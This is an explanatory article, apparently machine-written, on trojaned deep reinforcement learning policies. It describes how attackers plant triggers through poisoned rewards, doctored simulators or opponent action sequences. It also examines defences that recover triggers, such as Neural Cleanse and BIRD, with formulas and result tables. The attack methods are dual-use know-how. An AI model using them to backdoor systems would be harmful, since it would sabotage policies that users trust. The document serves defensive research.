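# Recovering the Hidden Triggers of Trojaned Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies

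## Trojaned policies and what it means to recover a trigger

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a series of decisions, such as the moves in a video game or the joint movements of a robot, by rewarding it for good results. The trained network is called a policy. A trojaned policy (many papers write "backdoored") is one that somebody has trained or altered to behave normally except when a particular signal, the trigger, appears in its observations. It then acts against its task. Training takes a lot of simulated play and computing time, so users often download a finished policy or pay somebody else to train one, and whoever trained it may have planted a trojan. Watching the policy play does little to reveal the trojan, because a well-chosen trigger never appears in ordinary play.

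Trigger recovery infers the trigger from the finished policy. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) looks for a pattern that leads the policy to estimate high future reward. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) searches for the features that explain the agent's actions in episodes it lost, and *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches over sequences of moves. In each case, the recovered trigger is the defender's estimate of the planted trigger, which the attacker built into the policy, and the two may differ.

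### A Pong agent and its value network

In Pong, the Atari table-tennis game in which two paddles bat a ball across the screen, the state is the full set of facts that determine what can happen next: where the ball and paddles are and how they are moving. The observation is what the agent playing the game receives, which in this case is the screen image. Researchers conventionally shrink this image to a grey frame of 84 by 84 pixels, and usually stack the last few frames so that the ball's direction is visible. Papers on trojans mostly use "state" for both, which causes problems only when someone tampers with the observation without changing the game itself.

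The policy, written π, takes the observation and assigns a probability to each action (paddle up, paddle down or stay put). The agent receives a reward of +1 when it wins a point and −1 when it loses one. Its return is the total reward over an episode, which in Pong is one game. Training adjusts the policy to maximize its expected return, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

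Many training algorithms also train a value network, which predicts future return from either a state, V(s), or a state and an action, Q(s, a). The difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the action's advantage, or how much better it is than the policy's average choice in that state. If the ball is dropping towards the bottom corner, V may be moderate while Q is high for "down" and low for "up". Training then makes "down" more likely in similar frames, without checking where the rewards came from.

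### How a false reward plants a trojan

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) exploited that gap in *TrojDRL*, which they describe as the first training-time trojan attack on deep reinforcement learning agents. Their trigger is a 3×3 patch of one visible shade in the upper left corner of the newest frame. The attacker sits between the game and the agent, and on a small share of training steps stamps the patch onto the frame and rewrites the reward.

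In a targeted attack, the trigger forces one fixed action, such as making the Pong agent move down whenever the square is showing. On half of the stamped frames, the attacker forces "down" and reports a reward of +1, whatever happened to the ball. On the other half, the attacker forces some other action and reports −1. If every stamped frame received +1, the value network would learn to assign high values to stamped frames whatever the agent did, V would rise along with Q, and "down" would have no particular advantage. An attacker who cannot dictate moves can give +1 when the agent happens to choose "down" and −1 when it does not. Kiourti and colleagues found that stamping 20,000 of 80 million training frames, or 0.025%, could be enough. Across their games, the targeted agents took the chosen action 99% to 100% of the time with the patch in view.

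In an untargeted attack, the trigger causes random or varying bad actions. The attacker forces a random move on each stamped frame and rewards every such move with +1, so the policy learns to act randomly when it sees the trigger. This took more poisoned frames than a targeted attack but did about the same damage. In Breakout, the brick-breaking game, an agent trojaned this way lost a life after an average of 20 consecutive stamped frames, compared with 723 for a normally trained agent. Without stamps, the trojaned agent lasted 741 frames, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack.

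Only a targeted trojan gives a defender a single action to look for. The two attacks also affect the value network differently. In the untargeted attack, every stamped frame is rewarded, so V itself should rise when the patch appears. In the targeted attack with forced moves, the false rewards cancel on average, and the inflated value attaches to the patch combined with "down", so it shows in Q and much less in V. The usual summary, that the policy and value network both learn to value the bad action, is correct but incomplete, because a method that relies on the value network must distinguish between V and Q.

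Attackers most commonly plant trojans by falsifying rewards, but in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted them through a doctored simulator, without seeing or changing the agent's rewards.

### An opponent's moves as the trigger

To use a patch as a trigger, an attacker must be able to alter the agent's observation. This is easy in an emulator and possible with physical robots. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, used small printed patches to activate trojans in a TurtleBot3. In a contest between two agents, the attacker may control the opponent but have no direct access to the victim's observations. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, built a trojan for this case that is triggered by a sequence of the opponent's actions over several time steps.

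The attackers first trained an agent to lose quickly. They fixed the opponent's policy, reversed the sign of the reward and added a constant penalty for every step, so that the agent did best by failing soon. It failed in 12.2% to 51.3% fewer steps than an agent that did nothing. Speed matters because the trigger is brief, and the trojaned agent has to keep losing after it ends by relying on a memory that fades over some hundreds of steps. Next, they wrote a composite player that follows a winning policy until the trigger appears and the losing policy from then on. Because anyone reading the composite's code would spot the switch, they recorded its games, both with and without the trigger, and trained a single network with memory to imitate them, which reproduced both behaviours without a visible switch.

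The chosen trigger was standing still. The table shows the victim's win rate over 1,000 simulated games in each setting, with two normal agents for comparison.

| Game | Trigger shown | No trigger | Two normal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 23.8% | 49.9% | 51.0% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 9.9% | 47.1% | 47.4% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.0% | 49.9% | 49.5% |
| Sumo | 10.9% | 28.1% | 35.5% |

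The victim's win rate drops by 17 to 37 percentage points, but the trigger doesn't always make it lose more often. In Run to Goal with humanoid bodies, the victim's losses fell from 52.2% to 20.8% of games because 69.3% of the triggered games ended in a tie. The effect also depends on how long the opponent stands still. In a separate test on the ant version, the victim won 40.9% of games when the opponent stood still for five steps and 5.0% when it stood still for a hundred.

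This victim policy learned by imitation and was never given a false reward for responding to the trigger. Imitation does not require a value network, so the argument that a poisoned reward leads to a poisoned value estimate does not automatically apply to it.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, call the two families instant and sequential triggers. Chen, Chin and colleagues combine them by treating a patch as a sequence of length one. *PolicyGuard* (2026) also uses a single definition for both, describing a trojaned policy as a winning policy for ordinary states and a failing policy for states where the trigger is explicitly or implicitly present.

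### The formal statement

Write s for the state at time t, P for the rule by which the game moves on, and Δ for the trigger, an array of the same shape as the observation and zero almost everywhere. Under a patch attack, in the notation of Chen, Guo and colleagues slightly simplified,

s′ₜ = sₜ + Δ,  aₜ = π(s′ₜ),  sₜ₊₁ ~ P(sₜ, aₜ).

The agent chooses its action from s + Δ, while the game evolves from the true state s. The patch can therefore affect the game only by changing the agent's actions. In Pong, for example, it does not deflect the ball, but it can change how the agent moves its paddle.

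Kiourti and colleagues write the stamping with a mask m, an array that is 1 where the patch sits and 0 elsewhere:

s′ = (1 − m) ∘ s + m ∘ Δ,

where ∘ multiplies the arrays entry by entry. In this version the patch replaces the pixels underneath and is not added to them. Over a background that never changes the two forms come to the same thing. Over a moving part of the screen they do not, because the amount one would have to add then differs from frame to frame.

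The first set of equations must be changed when the trigger is an opponent's behavior, because that behavior changes the true state as well as the observation. When the other wrestler stops moving, for example, its body is in a different place than it would otherwise have been. The next state then depends on both players' actions, and the trigger is a sequence a₁, a₂, …, a_T of the opponent's actions.

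Kiourti and colleagues also set out conditions on return that distinguish a trojaned policy from one that is merely bad. They use a clean environment, in which the trigger never appears, and a poisoned one, in which it does. In the clean environment, the trojaned policy must earn nearly the same return as a normally trained policy. In the poisoned environment, its return should fall as far as possible. The normally trained policy should do about equally well in both. This last condition matters for recovering a trigger because neural networks also have weaknesses that nobody planted, and small changes to a frame can disrupt a normally trained policy too. A pattern that makes the agent play badly is therefore not by itself evidence of a trojan, and a search can find one of these natural weaknesses instead of the trigger.

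The search space is also large. The 3×3 patch covers 9 of the 7,056 pixels in an 84×84 frame, about 0.13%. A defender who knew that the trigger was a 3×3 square of a single grey shade could just about try all the candidates. There are some 1.7 million (6,724 positions times 256 shades), and each would need testing in play. Without that knowledge, enumeration is infeasible, because there are roughly 10²⁹ ways to pick nine pixels from the frame, even before choosing their shades, and the defender does not know that the number is nine. Action-sequence triggers are no easier to search for. The humanoid body in the two-player games has 17 joints, so with one control value per joint, a ten-step trigger is a point in a 170-dimensional continuous space.

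### Deciding, recovering and repairing

Papers in this field often use "defending against" trojans to cover three tasks. These are deciding whether a policy is trojaned, recovering the trigger as a pattern or a sequence, and repairing the policy so that it plays properly even when the trigger is present. Kiourti and colleagues already separated these tasks as detecting, identifying and mitigating, but success at one is easily mistaken for success at another.

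Detecting a trojan, recovering its trigger and mitigating its effects can each be done without the others. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, trained a classifier on the activity of a policy's neurons during clean play. In a grid-world navigation task, it flagged up to 92% of the episodes containing a trigger, with 3% false alarms, but it did not estimate what the trigger was. Yu and colleagues monitor the policy's action probabilities for drift while it runs and substitute safer actions, also without recovering the trigger. Yuan and colleagues repair any policy they receive without first determining whether it is trojaned.

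Recovering a trigger makes the other two tasks easier. With a candidate trigger, a defender can test whether a policy is trojaned by inserting the pattern into a clean game and checking whether the return collapses. Chen, Guo and colleagues use this test, so their method puts recovery before detection.

Repair depends more directly on recovering the trigger. Further training in a clean environment fails because the trigger never appears there, so nothing pushes the policy to unlearn its response. In Breakout, Chen, Guo and colleagues tested trojaned policies that scored 298 in clean play and 8.0 under the planted trigger. Clean retraining raised the score under the trigger only to 10.6. Retraining with the recovered trigger on the screen and the true reward in force raised it to 269. The recovered trigger doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the method also resets the neurons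 that respond most strongly to it. In a StarCraft battle fought by a team of agents, the team won 90.7% of games under the planted trigger after retraining with the reset, but 6.7% after the same retraining without the reset.

If a policy's return recovers after repair, the repair worked, but this does not prove that the defender found the attacker's trigger. A recovered trigger's fidelity is how closely it matches the planted one in position and values. Chen, Guo and colleagues designed the neuron reset so that it would work even if the recovered trigger had the wrong shape or size.

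### What a defender may hold

Methods differ in what they require the defender to have as much as in how they search. The most generous assumption is that the defender has the policy's weights, the value network from training, and a clean environment to experiment in. Chen, Guo and colleagues assume the defender has all three, but not the computing power to train a new policy from scratch. Vyas and colleagues assume a defender, such as the owner of a self-driving car, who has the weights and a clean environment but cannot do any retraining.

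Yuan and colleagues object to requiring a clean environment. For a self-driving car, that would be a private simulator of roads and traffic that no attacker could reach, which most users could not obtain. Their defender works in the same possibly poisoned environment as the attacker and has recordings of episodes in which the agent failed, so the attack must already have succeeded a few times.

Black-box access is the most restrictive setting. The defender can query the policy and watch its behaviour but cannot see its weights, as when a company sells a policy through an online interface. Chen, Chin and colleagues work in this setting but also give the defender a simulator for trying out candidate triggers. This is a significant addition, and it partly restores the test environment that Yuan and colleagues did without.

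| Method | What the defender needs | Returns a trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD, by Chen, Guo and colleagues | Policy weights, value network, clean environment | Yes |
| SHINE, by Yuan and colleagues | Policy weights, recordings that include failed episodes | Yes |
| Plan2Cleanse, by Chen, Chin and colleagues | Queries to the policy, a simulator | Yes |
| Activation classifier, by Vyas and colleagues | Policy weights, clean environment | No |
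| BehaviorGuard, by Yu and colleagues | Action probabilities, statistics from clean play | No |

### Test environments and the F1 score

Most of the evidence comes from three groups of environments. Researchers test patch triggers in Atari games, which are single-player video games with a handful of discrete actions. They usually test action-sequence triggers in two-player games run in the MuJoCo physics simulator, where two jointed bodies compete in a race, a blocking contest or a sumo bout. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a team of cooperating agents fights small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, and the trigger is again a patch-like change to what an agent observes.

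Results often arrive as an F1 score, which combines two simpler measures. Precision is the share of the things a method picked out that were correct. Recall is the share of the correct things that it managed to pick out. F1 is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and it runs from 0 to 1, staying low if either part is low. Suppose the planted patch has 9 pixels and a method returns 12, of which 6 lie on the patch. Precision is 6/12, recall is 6/9, and F1 is about 0.57.

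Papers on trojaned policies use F1 to measure different things. Yuan and colleagues use it for fidelity, comparing a recovered trigger with the planted one. Vyas and colleagues compute it over episodes, based on whether their classifier flagged the ones with a trigger. Chen, Guo and colleagues compute it over policies, five trojaned and five clean in each test, so their score does not reflect where the recovered pixels were. With only ten policies, the score also changes in coarse steps. Wrongly flagging one clean policy gives 0.909, missing one trojaned policy gives 0.889, and calling all ten trojaned gives 0.667.

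## Searching for a pattern that forces a chosen action

Trigger inversion, which recovers a trigger by searching on the finished network, began with image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. The best-known method is *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). Suppose an attacker has trained a classifier of handwritten digits to answer "4" whenever a small white square appears in the corner. Adding the square turns a picture of any other digit into a "4", so the change needed is never larger than the square. Turning every picture into a "7" takes a much larger change, because the attacker built no shortcut to that label. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that produces each label and flags any label that needs an unusually small change.

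A defender can use the method on a policy by treating each action as a label. Chen, Guo and colleagues did this to get baselines for their own method, as did Yuan and colleagues. Both groups recorded states and actions from the policy's play, then searched for a pattern for each possible action.

### The objective and the outlier test

For a chosen action a*, the search looks for the mask m and pattern p that minimize

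Σₛ −log π(a* | (1 − m) ∘ s + m ∘ p) + λ‖m‖₁,

where the sum runs over the recorded states. The mask works as in the stamping formula of Kiourti and colleagues, except that its entries may also lie between 0 and 1, which lets the search adjust it gradually by following gradients through the policy's weights. The first term is small when the policy almost always chooses a* in the altered states. A probability of 0.99 costs 0.01 per state, while a probability of 1/6 costs 1.79. The second term is the mask's size, the sum of its entries, multiplied by a weight λ. If λ is too high, the best mask is empty and forces nothing. If it is too low, the mask can spread across the frame and overwrite the game.

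The search applies the same mask and pattern to every state. Small changes tailored to a single image can fool most networks, but they usually fail on other images. A planted trigger has to work on nearly all images, so requiring one mask and pattern for every state helps distinguish it from those changes.

The method returns the smallest pattern that works, which may differ from the one the attacker planted. If four pixels of a nine-pixel patch are enough to force the action, the size penalty pushes the search to drop the other five. The result would have perfect precision, a recall of 4/9 and an F1 score of about 0.62, even though the search met its objective. Neural Cleanse also uses one mask for all the colour channels of an image, but an Atari policy receives successive frames in place of colours. The patch that Kiourti and colleagues planted is only in the newest frame, so unless the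 defender gives each frame its own mask, the recovered pattern will cover the same pixels in the older frames too.

After running one search per action, the defender compares the mask sizes. The usual yardstick is the median absolute deviation (MAD): take the median size, measure how far each size lies from it, and take the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a small mask is then

(median size − mask size) / (1.4826 × MAD).

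The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve, so an index of 2 means roughly two standard deviations below the median. The test uses medians because a trojan should produce a single extreme value, which would distort a mean and an ordinary standard deviation. It assumes that most labels have no trigger.

Two later methods for classifiers, both published in 2022, change the search. Pixel, by Tao and colleagues, drops the mask and directly penalizes the change made to each pixel. FeatureRE adds a constraint on the network's internal features, because some triggers, such as a change in an image's style, have no fixed shape in the pixels. Both methods still need a target label, so most of the difficulties described below also apply to them.

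### Six sizes in Pong

Pong's paddle can only move up, move down or stay still, but the standard Atari interface lists each movement twice, with and without the fire button, which makes six actions. A defender therefore runs six searches, one per action, and gets six mask sizes. The searches are slow. Yuan and colleagues report an average of 12 hours for Neural Cleanse and 15 hours for FeatureRE on a single graphics processor.

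Six numbers are very few for an outlier test. The sizes below, in pixels, are invented to show how the index behaves.

| Case | Six mask sizes | Median | MAD | Index of the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small mask | 9, 60, 70, 75, 85, 100 | 72.5 | 12.5 | 3.4 |
| Two small masks | 9, 14, 70, 75, 85, 100 | 72.5 | 20 | 2.1 |
| Three small masks | 9, 14, 20, 75, 85, 100 | 47.5 | 35.5 | 0.7 |
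| No trigger, similar sizes | 60, 88, 90, 92, 94, 96 | 91 | 3 | 7.0 |

The test works with one small mask but barely works with two. Two could easily occur in Pong. If the attacker's target is "up", a slightly larger pattern may also produce "up with fire", since the policy gains little from choosing one over the other. With three small masks, none is an outlier. The last row shows a false alarm. Five of the sizes happen to lie close together, so an unremarkable mask of 60 pixels gets twice the index of the real trigger in the first row. Breakout has only four actions, so two small masks would already make up half the list.

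The index is sound when there are enough values to compare. Chen, Chin and colleagues use it to judge candidate action sequences in a race between simulated ants. They compare the damage from each candidate with the damage from 500 random sequences and set the cut-off at 4. Extra mask sizes can't be generated for comparison in the same way, because a game has only one for each action.

Yuan and colleagues skipped the outlier test and took the pattern with the fewest altered pixels as the trigger, so their method always reports a trigger, even for a policy that has no trojan. Chen, Guo and colleagues kept the test and found that both Neural Cleanse and Pixel did poorly at telling trojaned policies from clean ones. However, their main Atari comparison used untargeted attacks, which neither method was designed to handle.

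### Where actions stop behaving like labels

The method can work on a policy when the attack resembles an attack on a classifier. Kiourti and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a Breakout agent with a targeted trojan, and it returned a pattern close to the planted patch. They concluded that a defender who saw this pattern could arguably claim to have found the trigger. The result comes from one agent and was judged by eye, but they were presenting a new attack, so they had more to gain from showing that existing defences failed.

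On their untargeted Breakout agent, the same method returned a different pattern for each of the four actions, and none was the trigger. An untargeted trigger makes the agent act at random, so in Breakout it gives each action a probability of about 1/4. The planted trigger therefore has a loss of about 1.39 per state in all four searches, while a pattern that reliably forced the chosen action would have a loss near zero. Because the planted trigger isn't the best answer to any of the searches, running them for longer would only lead further away from it, towards whatever natural weaknesses the network has.

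A trigger that works only in some situations causes a related problem. An attacker could train a Pong agent to respond to the patch only when the ball is close to its paddle. The search averages over all the recorded states, and the agent would ignore the patch in most of them, so the true trigger would again score badly. Wang, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers of classifiers could restrict a trigger to certain kinds of input, and Kiourti and colleagues raise the possibility of triggers that affect only some of a network's outputs.

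Continuous actions have no list of labels to search through. A defender could divide the range of each of the humanoid's 17 joints into three levels, but this would give 3¹⁷, or about 129 million, combinations, each needing its own search. Yuan and colleagues and Chen, Guo and colleagues therefore report no Neural Cleanse results for the two-player games. In these games, the trigger is also an opponent's movement over several steps, which a mask over one observation does not describe.

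Even with a short list of actions and a targeted trigger, a policy differs from a classifier because a state may have no single right action. A good classifier is confident that a picture of a 7 shows a 7. In Pong, when the ball is travelling away from the agent, it hardly matters for a moment whether the paddle moves up or down. The policy may rate the two actions almost equally in such states, so a very small pattern can change the action it outputs. If many of the recorded states are like this, the search can find small masks for several actions even in a clean policy, which shrinks the gap in mask size that the method relies on.

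Forcing an action may also do no harm. A classifier fails whenever it outputs the wrong label, but a game-playing agent fails only when its return drops, and a few wrong moves may not lower the return if the agent has time to recover. Even the trojaned Breakout agents usually survived a run of stamped frames before losing a life. The Neural Cleanse objective does not include reward, so it cannot distinguish a pattern that sharply lowers the return from one that only causes harmless moves while the ball is far away.

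### Retraining on the recovered pattern

Wang, Yao and colleagues also repaired the classifier by retraining it to give the right label when the recovered pattern is present. A policy has no right labels to train on, so a defender has to put the pattern into the game and let the agent relearn from reward. Two groups tested this on Atari agents, using patterns from Neural Cleanse. The table gives average scores before and after retraining, both with the planted trigger in some of the frames and without it.

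| Test | Game | Trigger, before | Trigger, after | No trigger, before | No trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Breakout | 16.40 | 11.50 | 22.33 | 12.66 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Pong | −0.010 | −0.102 | 0.680 | 0.136 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Space Invaders | 108.3 | 293.7 | 685.3 | 301.6 |
| Chen, Chin and colleagues | Breakout | 16.25 | 6.45 | 22.93 | 8.22 |
| Chen, Chin and colleagues | Pong | 0.033 | −0.037 | 1.000 | 0.867 |

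In Breakout, retraining lowered the agent's score under the trigger in both tests. The agent also played much worse without the trigger, losing 43% of its score in one test and 64% in the other. Its performance depended less on whether the trigger was present, so the lower score under the trigger doesn't show that the trojan grew stronger. The same effect was clearer in Space Invaders, where the retrained agent scored about 300 with or without the trigger. That was higher than its previous score with the trigger, but less than half its previous score without it.

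In the Pong test by Yuan and colleagues, the agent lost most of its skill. In the later test by Chen, Chin and colleagues, it kept most of its skill but also kept the trojan, still losing about as many points as it won when the trigger appeared. They ended each episode at the first point, so scores could only run from −1 to 1. The score with the trigger fell from 0.033 to −0.037 after treatment, but this is not evidence of harm because the untreated score had a spread of ±0.145.

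In the StarCraft battles that Yuan and colleagues tested, retraining failed in a different way: the trojan did more damage to one team afterwards. That team, trained with an algorithm called COMA, won 62.0% of its games under the trigger before retraining and 21.9% after it, while its win rate without the trigger stayed above 96%.

Yuan and colleagues also retrained agents in the poisoned game without any recovered pattern. With the trigger present, these agents scored 20.37 in Breakout and 88.9% for the COMA team, and they outperformed agents retrained with Neural Cleanse's pattern in every game. They also outperformed agents retrained with FeatureRE's patterns in every game except Pong, even though those patterns were much closer to the planted patch.

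Yuan and colleagues' retraining procedure may be part of the reason. It keeps the policy close to its original behaviour in states that look clean, meaning those where the recovered pattern is absent. If that pattern is wrong, frames carrying the real trigger count as clean, and retraining preserves the behaviour it should remove. This would fit the StarCraft result, but it does not explain why the Atari agents lost their ability to play.

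Chen, Guo and colleagues found that inexact patterns caused problems even when they used their own method to find them. Adding random noise to the recovered pattern during retraining did not solve this, so they turned to resetting neurons. They report that, even with the reset, their own patterns gave better repairs than those from Neural Cleanse or Pixel.

For an untargeted trojan in Pong, Yuan and colleagues report that the agent scored 0.210 with the trigger present after retraining on the Neural Cleanse pattern, and 0.412 after retraining without a pattern. They give no score for the untreated agent, so it is unclear whether the pattern helped at all.

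All of these retraining results come from groups proposing rival methods, who had more reason to tune their own systems than to tune Neural Cleanse, whose results depend on choices such as the weight λ and the states recorded for the search. The two Atari comparisons are also not fully independent. Chen, Chin and colleagues planted their trojans by a different procedure, but they chose their poisoning rates and episode lengths to match the scores that Yuan and colleagues had reported, so the untreated Breakout agents' scores, 16.40 and 16.25, are close partly by design. The damage to Breakout play is large in both tests, and its direction is probably reliable for Neural Cleanse as these groups ran it. It is unknown how much better a carefully tuned version would do.

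## Searching for a pattern that the value network rates highly

Neural Cleanse needs a target action, which an untargeted trigger does not have. BIRD, the method of Chen, Guo and colleagues, works without one by searching for a small pattern that, when shown on the screen, raises the value network's predicted return as much as possible. The value network that the defender receives was trained on the attacker's false rewards, so it still predicts a high return for the moves that the attacker rewarded, even though the planted trigger makes the agent lose.

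The rise in the prediction depends on the false reward. Suppose that a skilled Pong agent wins a point every 40 steps and that the discount factor is 0.99. An accurate value network would predict a return of about 2.0 just after a point and 3.0 just before the next one. If an attacker stamps the patch on a single frame and gives a reward of +1 for any move, the return from that frame goes up by about 1, whatever is happening in the game. The patch therefore raises the prediction by about as much as the difference between the worst and best moments of normal play. Chen, Guo and colleagues describe the attacker's reward as "ultra-high". Kiourti and colleagues use only the normal reward for winning a point, but give it on steps that would usually earn nothing.

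### The objective

Slightly rewritten, the quantity that BIRD maximizes over the pattern Δ is

Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ π(a | s + Δ) Q(s + Δ, a).

Here ρ(s) is how often the policy visits state s in the clean environment, with later visits discounted. The inner sum is the predicted return in the altered frame, averaged over the actions the policy would take there. Both networks receive s + Δ, so a pattern can raise the score by changing the agent's action, the value network's output, or both.

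The same objective covers both untargeted and targeted trojans. In a simplified Pong with three moves, each move might have a predicted return of 2.5 in some clean frame. In an untargeted attack, the false reward raises all three returns to 3.5 when the patch appears, so the score is 3.5 even though the agent moves at random. In a targeted attack with forced moves, the return for "down" rises to 3.5 and the other two fall to 1.5, so a policy that chooses "down" 99% of the time scores 3.48.

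Chen, Guo and colleagues let the defender use either a state-value network, V, or an action-value network, Q. Their printed objective uses Q. The choice matters for a targeted trojan because the attacker's false rewards cancel out in V. In the example above, a V network predicts 2.5, the average of 3.5 and 1.5, as it would without the patch. Many algorithms for Atari games train only V. A defender who has only a V network may easily find the trigger of an untargeted trojan but get little signal from a targeted one.

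The Atari results in the main paper are for untargeted attacks. Chen, Guo and colleagues call these harder to detect than targeted attacks, which is true for a method that searches for one action at a time. For a search based on predicted return, untargeted attacks are probably easier to detect, because they inflate both V and Q.

### Penalties for size and roughness

Without further limits, the search tends to return noise for trojaned and clean policies alike. Chen, Guo and colleagues add two penalties. The L1 norm, R₁, is the total size of the changes, and R₂ measures roughness by the squared differences between adjacent pixels:

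R₁(Δ) = Σ |Δᵢⱼ|

R₂(Δ) = Σ (Δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − Δᵢⱼ)² + Σ (Δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − Δᵢⱼ)²

The search penalises size because an attacker wants to stay hidden. It penalises roughness because existing attacks use solid patches, which are easy to apply to physical objects, while noise is usually scattered. A solid 3×3 patch and nine isolated pixels both have an L1 norm of 9 if each pixel changes by 1. Away from the frame's edges, the patch has a roughness of 12 and the isolated pixels have a roughness of 36. Moving the patch into a corner, where Kiourti and colleagues put theirs, lowers its roughness to 6 because two of its sides have no neighbouring pixels.

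Squared differences also favour blurred edges. A drop from 1 to 0 between two pixels adds 1 to the roughness penalty, while two drops of 0.5 add only 0.5 in total. Because a planted patch has sharp edges, the roughness penalty spreads the recovered pattern beyond the patch, while the size penalty shrinks it, with the balance set by their weights, λ₁ and λ₂. Roughness also has a clear meaning only for images. In the two-player robot games, the observation is a list of positions and velocities, and adjacent entries may describe unrelated parts of a body.

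The printed objective needs two corrections before it is implemented. First, it adds λ₁R₁ and λ₂R₂ inside a maximization, which with positive weights would reward large, rough patterns. The surrounding text makes clear that these terms are meant to penalize such patterns, so they should be subtracted or given negative weights. Second, the formula applies the penalties to p, a variable between 0 and 1 from which BIRD computes the change as Δ = 2p − 1. This only divides the roughness penalty by four, but it makes the size penalty wrong, because an unchanged pixel (p = 0.5) would be penalized while a pixel darkened as far as possible (p = 0) would not. Applying both penalties to Δ matches the description in the text.

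### Drawing each pixel from a Beta distribution

BIRD learns a probability distribution for each pixel of Δ, draws many patterns from these distributions, and uses their average as the final pattern. Chen, Guo and colleagues chose this over adjusting the pixels directly because earlier work on explaining image classifiers had found that a generative model gave steadier and less noisy results than solving directly for the values of a perturbation.

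Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change to a pixel must lie between −1 and 1. The Beta distribution produces numbers between 0 and 1, and two positive parameters, α and β, set its shape. BIRD draws p from Beta(α, β) and sets the change to Δ = 2p − 1. Learning both parameters for every pixel of an 84×84 frame would require learning 14,112 numbers. Chen, Guo and colleagues fix α and write β = α + e, so they only have to learn e, which takes 7,056 numbers.

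The mean of Beta(α, α + e) is α/(2α + e), and the mean change to the pixel is therefore

2α/(2α + e) − 1 = −e/(2α + e).

With α = 1, the mean change is zero when e = 0. When e = 2, the mean of p is 1/4 and the mean change is −0.5, which darkens the pixel. When e = −0.5, the mean of p is 2/3 and the mean change is about 0.33, which brightens it. The table adds two more extreme values of e and gives the standard deviation of the individual draws.

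| e | β | Mean change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.39 |
| 18 | 19 | −0.90 | 0.10 |

The scale is lopsided because β must be positive, which keeps e above −α. With α = 1, values of e between −1 and 0 brighten the patch, and all values above 0 darken it. A search for a bright patch therefore has to set e quite precisely, and it can approach a change of 1 but never reach it.

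In the row for e = 0, the mean change is zero, but the draws are spread evenly between −1 and 1. If every pixel outside the patch had this distribution, each sampled frame would be mostly noise, and neither network could respond sensibly to the game. A real search would therefore probably need a larger α. At e = 0 the standard deviation is 1/√(2α + 1), so raising α from 1 to 100 cuts it from 0.58 to 0.07, or about 18 of the 255 grey levels, but each draw then explores less. Chen, Guo and colleagues report that their results are not sensitive to α, so either the values they tried were all large enough or the search works despite a lot of noise.

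Averaging the draws removes this noise from the final pattern, but it also weakens the size penalty. An L1 penalty can push a fixed number to exactly zero, but random draws are almost never zero, so the penalty leaves small changes in many pixels. To identify which pixels belong to the trigger, a defender therefore has to choose a cut-off. The ablations in the main paper cover BIRD's return test and neuron reset, so they do not show how much the Beta model contributes.

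### A different pattern for each state

A single value of e for each pixel gives one pattern for the whole game. To handle an attacker who moves or reshapes the patch from frame to frame, Chen, Guo and colleagues make e the output of a neural network, f(s), which takes the current state and returns one number per pixel. The recovered pattern for a state is then

Δₛ = 2α/(2α + f(s)) − 1.

If the trigger never changes, f can return the same numbers for every state.

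Although the paper does not mention it, a pattern that varies with the state can also exactly reproduce a patch that replaces the pixels of a moving background. A fixed Δ cannot do this because BIRD adds its pattern to the frame, and the values it must add change with the background.

The drawback is that the printed objective does not require f to return similar patterns for different states, even when the states are alike. Neural Cleanse rules out many natural weaknesses by requiring one pattern to work on every input. With f(s), the search can tailor a pattern to each frame, and the small changes that fool ordinary networks are usually tailored in this way. The two penalties still limit the patterns, and one output may be easier for a network to learn than thousands, but this gives weaker protection than requiring a single shared pattern.

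There is little evidence that f(s) recovers a moving trigger, because Chen, Guo and colleagues had no strong one to test the search on. They tried to build one for Space Invaders by letting the patch change shape and location between states, but the attack was weak even after careful tuning. The agent's average score fell from 580 to 510 in the untargeted version and to 445 in the targeted one, compared with 19 for a fixed patch.

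In a later test, Yu and colleagues used a patch that appeared in the four corners of the screen, one at a time, over four steps. They measured the share of the lost performance that each defence restored, with 1 meaning full recovery. BIRD scored 0.737, compared with an average of 0.883 on ordinary attacks. This trigger depends on the order of the corners as well as the patch's location, so either could have caused the lower score.

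### Training the search with REINFORCE

BIRD trains f with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes choices more likely when they lead to high scores. In this case the choice is a pattern, and the trojaned policy stays fixed. Each round takes a state from the policy's clean play, uses f to set the Beta distributions, and draws a pattern. BIRD adds the pattern to the state, reads off the policy's action probabilities and the predicted return, and subtracts the penalties to get a score. It then changes f's weights, θ, in the direction

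score × ∇θ log B(p),

where B(p) is the probability density of the pattern it drew. Patterns with high scores become more likely and those with low scores become less likely.

The calculation uses the outputs of the policy and value networks but no gradients through either, so a defender could in principle run this part of BIRD without seeing any weights, although repairing the policy afterwards requires them. Each draw needs only one evaluation of the two networks, because the value network's prediction replaces playing the game to the end.

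Chen, Guo and colleagues give a different reason for avoiding gradients through the value network. They want patterns that change what the agent does, and following those gradients could produce patterns that wrongly raise the network's prediction without changing the agent's actions. Avoiding the gradients makes such patterns harder to find, since random draws rarely produce small, finely tuned changes to thousands of pixels, but it does not exclude them. REINFORCE estimates the gradient of the whole score, which includes the value network's response to s + Δ, so any pattern that raises the prediction still gets a higher score, whether or not the agent acts differently.

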